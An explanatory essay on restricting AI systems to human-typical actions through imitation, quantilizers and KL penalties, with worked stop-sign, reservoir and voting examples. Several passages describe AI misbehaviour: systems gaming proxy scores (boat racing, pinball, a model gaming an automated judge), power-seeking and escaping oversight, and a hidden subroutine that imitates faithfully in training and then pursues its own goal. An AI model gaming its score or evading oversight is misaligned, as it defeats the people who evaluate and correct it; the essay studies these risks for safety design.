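# When restricting AI to human-typical actions makes outcomes less safe

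## What it means to restrict an AI to human-typical actions

One way to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe is to let it do only what people in its position commonly do. Engineers use versions of this idea in self-driving cars and chatbots, and theorists have proposed it for far more capable systems. People seldom cause catastrophes, so a system that acts as they do should seldom cause one. But it will also make the mistakes that people commonly make.

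Take stop signs. A driver in the United States who reaches one must by law come to a complete stop, and most do not. For NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, reporters filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections. Roughly 24% came to a full stop, nearly 71% slowed and rolled through, and 5.5% did not stop at all. At empty junctions drivers comply even less: McKelvie and Schamer found in 1988 that full stops fell to 15% when no other vehicle was present, according to *Stop Sign Compliance*, a list of such studies. Nearly every one of these rolls ends harmlessly, but across a whole country the exceptions add up. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022) cites figures from 2003 of about 700,000 crashes a year at American stop intersections, nearly a third of them with injuries, and attributes nearly 70% of the crashes to stop-sign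 violations. (That share does not separate slow rolls from other violations.)

Suppose a manufacturer requires its car to drive as people do. At an empty junction, the car will usually roll through the stop sign. Tesla designed software to do this and recalled it in 2022.

### Policies, copies and proxies

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *human action distribution* is how often people take each possible action in a given situation. At the Connecticut junctions, about 71% of arriving drivers rolled, 24% stopped fully and 5.5% drove through. An action is *human-typical* if it has substantial probability under that distribution, whether or not it is a good one. Rolling and stopping are both human-typical, but reversing away from the sign at speed is not. Whether driving through counts depends on where the designer sets the threshold.

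The policy that a system must stay close to is its *base policy*. Engineers almost never have the human action distribution, only recordings of what some people did, so they usually build the base policy by *imitation learning*, which means training a system to predict and reproduce recorded human actions. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) gives the standard formulation, in which training searches for the policy that differs least from the expert's. The popular method, behavioural cloning, adjusts the system to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This objective doesn't account for whether an action was wise. A perfect copy of the Connecticut drivers would roll rather than stop 71% of the time, and a version that always took the most probable action would roll every time.

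Besides copying, the other source of a system's behaviour is optimising a score. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they have the system optimise a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its points. It collected them by circling in one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never completed the race.

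### Three forms of the restriction

The simplest form of restriction is to have the system copy people. It estimates what a person would do in a given situation and does that, without trying to maximize a score.

A *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's actions by the proxy, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q*, and draws one at random from what remains. Jessica Taylor proposed the method, and *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a system that maximises its score. In the stop sign example, the car's behaviour still depends heavily on the proxy. If *q* is one tenth and the proxy rewards short travel times, the drivers who never stopped rank first. They fill 5.5 of the top 10 percentage points and rollers fill the rest, so the car drives straight through the sign 55% of the time. If the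 proxy rewards caution instead, the top tenth consists entirely of full stops and the car always stops. In both cases, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the drivers.

With a *KL penalty*, the system optimises the proxy but is penalised for moving away from the base policy. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ, which grows large when the system often does something that the base policy almost never does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from a plain-language version of this rule and notes that developers of all the leading language models of the time trained them this way. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the method to driving, with a simulated driver that practised for 20 billion steps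 while a KL penalty kept it close to a fixed imitation of human drivers. The designer sets the strength of the penalty, which determines whether the system behaves more like a copy of the base policy or an unrestricted optimiser.

### The case for copying people

The reason to restrict an AI to human-typical actions is that a flawed proxy becomes less reliable as optimisation gets stronger. A weak optimiser with a flawed score often does roughly what its designers intended, because the easiest ways to raise the score are the ones they had in mind. A strong optimiser searches further and finds some ways to raise the score without doing the job.

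Carey built three small tests of this. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the trained optimiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, the proxy for hopping forward was how far a simulated body leaned, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and scored points. All three optimisers did well on the proxy and badly on the real task. Imitators and quantilizers that learned from recorded human play did better than the optimisers on the real task in all three tests. A strict quantilizer clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games. These are toy problems, but they isolate the mechanism well, because the human players avoided the tricks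 without being told to.

That last point matters most for more powerful systems. To forbid bad actions one by one, a designer has to think of them first. MIRI's example is a system with the goal of lowering cancer rates, which could succeed by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. Few people would think to forbid that, but a base policy drawn from human behaviour makes it improbable anyway, because doctors do not do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the analogy of a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple without inspecting any. A hard optimiser with a slightly wrong idea of a good apple may choose only among bad ones.

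Cohen and colleagues collect several theoretical results on why the stakes rise with a system's ability. In a world of limited resources, a system that maximises a score covering only some of what people value can do arbitrarily badly on the rest. Optimal policies also tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals. A sufficiently capable system would likely recognise an incentive to escape human oversight and take control of its own reward. If an extremely high score on a proxy for what people value is itself a bad sign, then a rule that gives up the highest scores gives up something its designers should not want.

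How much the rule protects a system depends on how strictly it limits the system's actions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the KL penalty keeps a language model near the kinds of answers on which its score is trustworthy. Without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the score. But the penalty doesn't always prevent such exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a language model to score well with an automated judge and tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed that the model was gaming the first one at every setting. The safety case is therefore strongest for the system that has no score to game.

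### Would a good imitator be safe at any level of ability?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), published in *AI Magazine*, argues that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few of those who might would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person on both counts. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, and an advanced imitator is one for which that training has succeeded.

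Most of their article answers people who doubt this. The main objection is that a goal-directed subroutine might form inside the imitator and hijack it. In the best-known version, the subroutine imitates people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter adapt this version from work by Hubinger and colleagues on a different kind of training. They give two replies. First, a subroutine that exists only because it helps predict human actions does not need to believe in a world that continues after the current prediction, so it has no reason to plan for one. Second, its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. They argue that this job is trivial, so training should replace the subroutine with something simpler or put its capacity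 to better use. They concede that this second reply depends on how the network is built and does not settle the matter.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) raises the worry that an imitator could learn that people plan without learning that they do so over limited periods and with limited ambition. Such a learner would be a dangerous planner even though it had studied only people. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human in the data has ever planned like that, so a learner that has to fit all the data will learn the limits as well. This seems right for a fully trained imitator but is less reassuring for a partly trained one. A commenter in the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* suggested that the learner may grasp planning in general some time before it grasps planning "like a human, warts and all".

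A different reply disputes the premise about people. When Grilo (2024) posted the preprint of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on a discussion forum, a reader named Matthew objected that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so we can't tell from this who would want to. Matthew argued that there is "zero data" on what a person would do with such power, so an imitator that had it would be extrapolating. Grilo answered that few people seek power on that scale, that people gain power gradually, that many imitators would hold one another in check, and that hardly anyone who ruled the world would want everyone else dead. Matthew granted the last point with moderate confidence but disputed the first, guessing that more than one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could keep and spend it. Matthew also thinks imitators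 are probably safe, but on the grounds that they will not be very powerful.

The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Even a ruler with ugly motives usually wants subjects, so the conclusion about extinction can hold with weaker evidence of human restraint. The argument cannot support the broader claim that a faithful copy of people would be safe to put in charge of things. It also applies only to an AI that purely imitates people. Cohen and Hutter say they fear long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible, and both quantilizers and KL-penalised systems reintroduce some of that optimisation.

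### What "human-typical" leaves out

It is easy to hear "acts like a person" as praise, and three other ideas tend to slip in with it.

Human approval is a different standard from typicality. Most drivers make rolling stops, but police can fine them for it. An expert can also endorse a move that nobody had thought of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a training method in which the system looks only a short way ahead and learns from an overseer's approval of its actions. This ties the system to human judgement, which may be better or worse than human habit.

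"Human-typical" can also mean what an exemplary person would do. A driving instructor on test day stops at every sign, so a company could record only instructors. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes something similar, a base policy learned from a group of contented people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Choosing the demonstrators improves the imitation, but the AI can still learn whatever mistakes those people make. One commenter on the proposal asked how a learner could concentrate on people's values and strategic reasoning and skip their biases and error tendencies. The commenter was concerned about wasted computation, but the difficulty also affects safety, because a learner that aims to predict people accurately has to predict their errors too.

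Restricting an AI to human-typical actions does not limit it to human-level ability. Copies of people could run much faster than people do, and in very large numbers, so a system can keep to human-typical actions and still outperform any human organisation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This would cap a system's ability rather than restrict which actions it may take.

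### Which harm dominates

About a quarter of drivers come to a full stop at the stop sign, so the better action there is already human-typical, and a designer who knows to ask for it can get it. The restriction does more harm where the better action is a *deviation*, meaning an action that people in that situation rarely or never take. The restriction depends only on how rare an action is, so it applies equally to a strange manoeuvre that would have prevented a crash and one that would have caused a crash, if people perform both equally rarely.

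A restriction aimed at rare disasters may leave ordinary harm in place. It is worth having when the disasters it prevents, weighted by how likely an unrestricted system was to cause them, outweigh the everyday harm that such a system would have avoided and the usefulness lost. Google DeepMind researchers expect that making a system optimise less hard across the board would reduce performance too much to be a good safety measure. The balance depends on how hard the system optimises its proxy, how often people make the mistake it would copy, and whether anyone can intervene before an unusual action does harm. A car approaching an empty junction has few ways to cause a catastrophe but could repeat a bad human habit at every stop sign, so it is a poor guide to whether to restrict a system that could switch off its own oversight.

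## What the mathematical guarantees allow and what they block

A quantilizer and a KL penalty each come with a formula for how far a system can move from human behaviour. Both formulas use only how often people take an action and how well it scores on the proxy.

### How a quantilizer limits cost

Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* under the human action distribution, U(a) its proxy score, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Q is constructed by ranking the actions from highest score to lowest and adding up their human probabilities until the total reaches *q*. Every action above that cut-off gets its human probability divided by *q*, the action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. With *q* = 1, the result is plain imitation. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches a system that always takes the highest-scoring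 action that people ever take.

Carey sets out the proof of the central inequality, which is short. Above the cut-off, Q(a) is exactly D(a)/q, and below it Q(a) is zero. At the cut-off, the leftover probability can't exceed D(a)/q, because giving that action its full D(a)/q would bring the total to one or more. So for every action:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or greater, which the proxy leaves out. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. Applying the inequality to each term gives:

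expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of human behaviour

The main result of Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers limits how much harm a system can do relative to its base policy. According to MIRI's summary, a system that draws from the top 10% of actions does at most 10 times as much harm as the base policy, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

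A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, asked whether a superintelligence could get around the limit by generating thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. It could not, as long as the probabilities come from human behaviour. The limit on each action's probability still holds when the probabilities are added together, so all the variations combined can be at most 1/q times as likely as they were among people.

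Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same cost guarantee achieves a higher score. If a policy took one action more than 1/q times as often as people do, and all the hidden cost lay in that action, the policy would break the guarantee. A designer who knows nothing about where the costs lie can't rule this out, and so has to cap every action. The highest-scoring policy under that cap takes the best-scoring actions as often as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does. A designer who knew that some rare action was harmless could exempt it, but the theorem assumes no such knowledge.

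LessWrong's page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Some commenters on the introductory post thought it would be easy to approximate with a language model that imitates people, by sampling N actions and taking the one with the best score. This method has nearly the same property as a quantilizer, because an action can be chosen only if it appears in the sample, so its probability is at most N times its human probability.

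### A costly baseline gives a weak guarantee

The bound is a multiple of the rate at which people already cause harm. American drivers had about 700,000 crashes a year at stop intersections, according to 2003 figures. If quantilizers with *q* = 0.1 replaced all of those drivers, the bound would permit ten times as many crashes, or seven million. This worst case would occur only if the proxy ranked every crash-causing action in the top tenth, but the theorem rules out only higher totals. The guarantee is therefore useful only for harms that people cause so rarely that ten times the human rate is still acceptable.

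The guarantee is also weak where ordinary actions have very large effects, both good and bad. MIRI reports that Taylor showed quantilizers behave poorly in this case. Suppose people's decisions in some job do an average of 100 units of harm and 101 units of good. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may do 1,000 units of harm, and no matching inequality ensures that the good increases too.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the relative guarantee with an absolute one. The user chooses the highest average loss they will accept. The method then caps the probability of each action in an optimised policy at β times its probability under a safe base policy, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It chooses β using data recorded under the safe policy. To estimate a candidate policy's loss, it reweights each recorded outcome by how much more often the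 candidate would take that action than the safe policy would, and adds one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss. It raises β step by step and stops before the estimated loss exceeds the user's limit.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, the share of proposals that broke the constraints quickly rose above 80%. With the cap, the user could control that share, and moderate limits slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. The guarantee is an average over situations, so it doesn't show that any particular action is safe. It also requires a base policy that already meets the user's limit. If people make a mistake more often than the user will tolerate, their behaviour can't serve as that policy.

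### The cap on corrections

The inequality limits corrections in the same way it limits disasters. If *q* = 0.1 and people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000. But if only 5% of people choose a safe action and the other 95% make a common mistake, the quantilizer can take the safe action at most 50% of the time and makes the mistake the rest of the time, even if the proxy ranks the safe action first by a wide margin.

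These limits have different practical effects. A disaster reaches its limit only if the proxy wrongly puts it near the top of the ranking, whereas a correction runs into its limit whenever the proxy ranks it correctly. The better the proxy, the less the cap protects and the more it costs. (Picking the best of ten samples does slightly worse than the quantilizer here. The safe action appears at least once in ten draws about 40% of the time.)

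The designer can loosen the cap by lowering *q*. For the system to take a correction every time, *q* can be no larger than the share of people who make that correction. But lowering *q* raises the limit on everything else, including the disaster:

| Share of people who make the correction | Largest *q* that lets the system always make it | Limit on a disaster that people cause once in a million decisions |
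|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.24 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | every time |

The top row matches the share of drivers who stopped fully at the Connecticut junctions, and at that rate the designer gives up little protection. If people make the correction as rarely as they cause the disaster, a quantilizer that always makes the correction has no guaranteed protection against the disaster.

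*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, another forum post, describes a task where the cap blocks almost every correct answer. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way the person does, so its imitation of the person usually fills in the grid wrongly. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its base policy will seldom solve the puzzle, although the AI could solve it directly and anyone could check the answer.

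The method of Prinster and colleagues can use data to justify a looser cap, but there is little data on actions that people rarely take. Suppose 1,000 decisions are on record, and in 50 of them someone took the safe action and nothing went wrong. A new policy that almost always takes this action would take it about 20 times as often as people did. Each of the 50 records then gets a weight of 20, as does the imaginary worst-case observation. The imaginary observation has 20/1,020 of the total weight, so the estimated loss is about 2% of the worst possible. If only one person in the 1,000 had taken the action, that record and the imaginary observation would have equal weight, and the estimate would be 50%. If nobody had taken it, only the imaginary observation would count, and the estimate would be 100%.

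### What a KL penalty charges

A KL penalty has no fixed cap. The system chooses a policy π that maximises its expected score minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution. The divergence is the average, over the actions the system takes, of ln(π(a)/D(a)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is:

π(a) ∝ D(a) · exp(U(a)/λ)

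The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to the right-hand side and then scaled to add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, call it π′ and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes a constant minus λ times the divergence between π and π′. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π = π′. The system starts from human habit and multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. (Errors in the score grow in the same way: *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a spurious feature in the score tilts the policy further.)

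If the safe action that 5% of people take scores one point more than the common mistake, and λ = 0.5, then the safe action's weight is 0.05 × exp(2), or about 0.37, against 0.95 for the mistake. The system takes the safe action about 28% of the time, more than five times the human rate. But it still makes the mistake in nearly three cases out of four, even though the better action correctly gets the higher score.

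The system stops there because taking the safe action more often would increase the divergence. Always taking an action that people take with probability *p* produces a divergence of ln(1/p), which is about 3.0 for *p* = 0.05. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1.5 points, which exceeds the safe action's one-point advantage over the mistake. For the system to take the safe action 95% of the time, the designer would have to reduce λ to about 0.17 or use a score that puts the safe action nearly three points ahead of the mistake.

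The KL penalty grows slowly as actions become rarer because it depends on the logarithm of their probability. Always taking a one-in-a-million action produces a divergence of 13.8, less than five times the figure for a one-in-twenty action, so a large enough score can outweigh the penalty for either. Suppose a flaw in the proxy gives a disastrous one-in-a-million action a score ten points higher than the only alternative. With λ = 0.5, a KL-penalized system takes the disastrous action more than 99% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000 decisions. However, the KL penalty also allows a rare correction if the score reflects its benefit strongly enough, while a quantilizer with a fixed *q* would block it.

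The Sudoku post places these two methods in one mathematical family, the Rényi divergences. KL divergence averages over all the system's actions. The measure at the far end of the family depends only on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, and a system penalised on this measure behaves as a quantilizer. Designers can choose measures in between, which penalise large increases in any one action's probability more heavily than KL does.

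KL penalties also add up over decisions. Ten successive actions, each taken by 5% of people, produce a total divergence of about 30. If each action raises the score, each gain can offset that action's penalty, and the total doesn't matter. But some corrections raise the score only once every step is complete, so the final gain has to offset the whole sum. A careful ten-step correction of this kind incurs more than twice the penalty of a one-in-a-million disaster that takes a single step.

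### When quantilizing is better than copying

Carey compares the guarantees of quantilizing, pure imitation and pure optimisation. He splits the true value of an action into the proxy score U(a) and a hidden part I(a), which contains everything the designer left out. Human demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the hidden part averages at least −k across them, so *k* limits how badly people do, on average, on matters the score omits. If a car's score counts only travel time, the crashes that rolling stops cause are part of *k*. Under this condition, a teacher may leave a requirement out of the written goal but has to show it in behaviour.

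Which method has the best guarantee depends on how an action's true value can differ from its score. If an action can be worse than its score suggests but never better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, which is the average score of the top fraction *q* minus *k*/*q*. For example, if people's actions average 5 points and their top tenth average 9, then with *k* = 0.2 imitation guarantees 4.8 points and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 guarantees 7. With *k* = 1, imitation guarantees 4 and the same quantilizer only −1. This quantilizer's guarantee falls ten times as fast as the imitator's when human habits get worse and *k* rises, so the designer would then need a larger *q* or plain imitation.

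If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimisation or pure imitation. If the best available action scores 12 and no action can be more than 3 points worse than its score, optimising guarantees 9 points. If the possible loss were 10 points, optimising would guarantee only 2, and imitation would be better as long as *k* was below 3.

If hidden losses and benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has a guarantee. A policy that differs from human behaviour must take some action less often than people do, and that action might have a large benefit that the score doesn't measure. For example, letting a pedestrian cross first delays the driver, so a quantilizer that ranks actions by travel time would drop this habit along with the bad ones.

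Carey also warns against a common shortcut, in which a system picks the one action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any exact action has probability zero in the demonstrations. A system that always picks one exact action can therefore incur unlimited hidden losses, no matter how human the action looks.

His three experiments only partly agree with the theory. Only the pinball game met the condition for quantilizing's guarantee, because the hidden part there was a penalty for trapping the ball and could never be positive. Yet quantilizers lost to plain imitation in pinball and one other game, while in hopping the strictest quantilizer (*q* = 0.01) won without a guarantee.

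Carey points out that a real quantilizer learns from a sample of human behaviour, not the full distribution, and copies the selected part imperfectly. Stricter selection leaves it fewer examples to learn from. The experiments used recordings of 901 attempts at the game with the car in the valley, 3,835 at hopping and 380 at pinball, so the top 1% for each game is about 9, 38 and 4 recordings. Four games are very little to learn pinball from, which may be why stricter selection showed no clear trend there, even in the proxy score.

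### Likely steps and unlikely plans

Most tasks involve many decisions, and a designer can apply the restriction to each step or to the plan as a whole. The two approaches can lead to very different behaviour, because a series of common actions can add up to something that people almost never do.

A system might decide each day whether to release water from a reservoir to generate electricity. Its records show the demand for electricity but not the water level, and operators released water on half of the days with typical demand. Twenty releases in a row would empty the reservoir. If operators made each day's choice independently, this would happen in about one twenty-day period in a million, and it would be rarer with real operators because they watch the level. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 can at most double the human probability of an action. If it works day by day and scores electricity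 output, it releases water every day, because it can raise the probability of a release from 0.5 to 1. The reservoir is empty after twenty days, although half of the operators would have approved each release. If the quantilizer ranked complete twenty-day schedules instead, it would choose this one at most about twice in a million periods.

In general, the factors multiply across steps. If each step can become 1/q times as likely, a plan of *n* steps can become 1/qⁿ times as likely, which is a factor of ten billion for ten steps and *q* = 0.1. This does no extra damage when the steps are independent and their harms add up, since the total stays within 1/q times the human total. The guarantee fails when the harm comes from the combination of steps, which is one reason Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Better records help to some extent. If the system had seen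 the water level, the step-by-step restriction would have stopped it partway, because operators don't drain a nearly empty reservoir. But a plan can also lead to situations that no operator has faced, where the base policy is only a guess.

Ranking whole plans closes this gap but lowers the cap on corrections. Suppose a car passes ten stop signs on a trip, and human drivers stop fully at each one 24% of the time, independently. A quantilizer that uses *q* = 0.1, ranks actions by caution and treats each sign separately stops fully at all ten. If it ranks whole trips instead, it samples from the most cautious tenth of human trips, which average just under five full stops. It then makes all ten full stops on at most one in about 158,000 trips.

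Real drivers are more consistent than this. If one driver in ten always comes to a full stop, the most cautious tenth of trips contains only full stops, so the whole-trip quantilizer always comes to a full stop too. A designer who records complete trips by individual drivers can therefore preserve good habits that are lost when the recordings are cut up and pooled.

Ranking whole plans may block success altogether on long and original work, such as finding a cure for a disease. If a plan has ten independent steps, each of which 5% of people would take, its probability under the human distribution is about one in ten trillion. Any *q* low enough to make such a plan likely would also remove the protection against almost every disaster.

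A designer can also restrict the situations that a system's actions lead to. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that the usual KL penalty on language models compares only the probabilities of actions. They propose comparing how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In the reservoir example, this comparison would detect the falling water level even if every release was typical. Training with their penalty gave better results on the true objective in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and on a language model. In some settings, they found it hard to prevent exploitation of the proxy and still improve meaningfully on the base policy when they penalized actions alone.

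They also recommend replacing KL with chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster as actions become rarer. In a single decision, always taking a one-in-twenty action produces a chi-squared divergence of 19, and always taking a one-in-a-million action produces 999,999. This gap is far larger than under KL, so a designer has more room to permit a fairly uncommon correction while deterring a very rare disaster. Both divergences are infinite for an action that people never take, even if it is the correction the situation needs.

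## Which human errors survive copying

When a system copies people by combining the behaviour of many of them, some of their mistakes cancel out, while others remain unchanged or get worse.

An *idiosyncratic error* varies from person to person or from day to day. For example, one tired clerk misreads a date on a form, and a colleague misreads a name. A *shared error* is one that most people make in the same situation, as when a badly designed form leads most clerks to write the date in the wrong box. If several clerks filled in the same form, comparing their copies would expose the misread date but not the misplaced one, because most of the copies would have the date in the same wrong box.

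### Sampling or taking the most common action

If 20% of people make a mistake in some situation and the rest act correctly, a system that samples from the human action distribution makes the mistake 20% of the time, and one that always takes the most common action never makes it. If 70% of people make the mistake, the sampling system makes it 70% of the time and the other system makes it every time. Always taking the most common action, the usual remedy for idiosyncratic errors, therefore makes shared errors more frequent.

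Engineers can also choose a setting in between by adjusting the *temperature*, a number that controls how strongly a system favours probable actions. At temperature 1 the system samples from the distribution it has learned, and near zero it almost always takes the most probable action. At 0.5, the standard formula squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to one.

| People who err | Errors at temperature 1 | Errors at temperature 0.5 | Errors near temperature 0 |
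|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |

A cap on departures from human behaviour does little to stop this. Raising the probability of a shared error from 70% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.4, which a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would allow.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of people are right, the most common answer is right when the other 60% split evenly among six wrong answers, but wrong when they all give the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models this with a "shared-misconception rate", the probability that a voter who errs gives the wrong answer that others who err tend to give. Extra votes don't help when that answer is more likely than the right one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of independent votes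 grows, the chance that the right answer beats a wrong one approaches 1 if the right answer is the likelier of the two, and 0 if it is the less likely.

Different patterns of human error can produce the same average error rate. Suppose people get 30% of cases wrong. In each case, three people in ten may err, and then a system that takes the most common action is always right. Or everyone may err on the same 30% of cases, and then the system is wrong as often as they are. Most real tasks are probably a mixture. If 20% of people err in 80 situations out of 100 and 70% err in the other 20, a system that samples from human actions errs 30% of the time, and one that takes the most common action errs 20% of the time. Taking the most common action cuts the average error rate by a third, but it is always wrong in the 20 situations where three people in ten act correctly.

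### Copies that outperform the people they copy

Copying a person's judgments can remove idiosyncratic errors, as an early study in psychiatry showed. The psychologist Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 patients from least to most psychotic, based on the results of a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings, with a weight for each of the 11 questionnaire scores. He built the formulas only to predict the clinicians' ratings and did not use the diagnoses. Yet 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. When Goldberg built them from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

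The formulas did better because they were consistent. A clinician who is bored or tired may rate the same profile differently on another day, while a formula always gives it the same rating. But a weighted sum also loses any real insight that depends on combinations of scores. Goldberg's equations separate the two effects. On average, removing the inconsistency raised the correlation with the true diagnosis by about 0.07 and losing the insight lowered it by a little under 0.05, so the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31.

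Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised the correlation to 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average lowered it slightly, to 0.33, since little inconsistency remained to remove. The best possible weighting of the same scores reached 0.46, and most of this gap is error the clinicians shared. The typical clinician's formula had a correlation of 0.68 with the best one, and the formula for the group's average had 0.72, so averaging hardly changed how the group weighed the evidence. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions about how much a piece of information is worth, a simulation of them will use a poor strategy too.

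In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a more striking effect in chess. They trained neural networks to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free online chess site. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The networks never saw the rules or a board, so they had to work out each position from the list of moves. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set at three different strengths, to get a rating.

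At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. The low temperature was essential because, as Zhang and colleagues proved, a system that samples from an equal mixture of several experts can't do better on average than the best of them. Its expected score is the average of theirs. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places. Lowering the temperature makes those blunders less likely. For the network trained on the weakest players, it raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but in some positions it rose by more than five, and those positions probably decided games.

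The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random slips. Consistent with this, in positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves varied less when the data included stronger players, which left less disagreement for a vote to resolve. They also say their results give no evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not. Taking the most common action never produces a deviation, because it only selects among things that people already do.

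*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, looked for other ways a model can surpass its source. They trained a language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. In one test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. This worked because the simulation chose each expert's false beliefs at random, so the experts gave many different wrong answers and the right one was usually the most common.

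Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions, so they tested a second route, in which experts write more often about what they know than about what they don't. With enough experts and a strong enough tendency to do this, the model became highly accurate even though each expert knew a small fraction of the facts. A model can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could, which produces an answer found nowhere in the recordings. The second route suits written knowledge better than everyday behaviour, because lawyers comment on law more than other people do, while every driver leaves a record at a stop sign, skilled or not.

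### Where voting fails

Researchers can easily test the arithmetic on language models by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. The errors in these tests come from models rather than people, but voting affects them in the same way. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other, because each model's most common answer was wrong on most problems. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because large gains on a few problems outweighed the many losses.

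Better models have fewer such problems, but the problems that remain are of the same kind. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering are wrong less often, but that their remaining errors concentrate on the same wrong answers. The researchers tried seven ways to give more weight to confident answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

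Polling different models helps less when they share blind spots, as they mostly did on a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with one another more when they are wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

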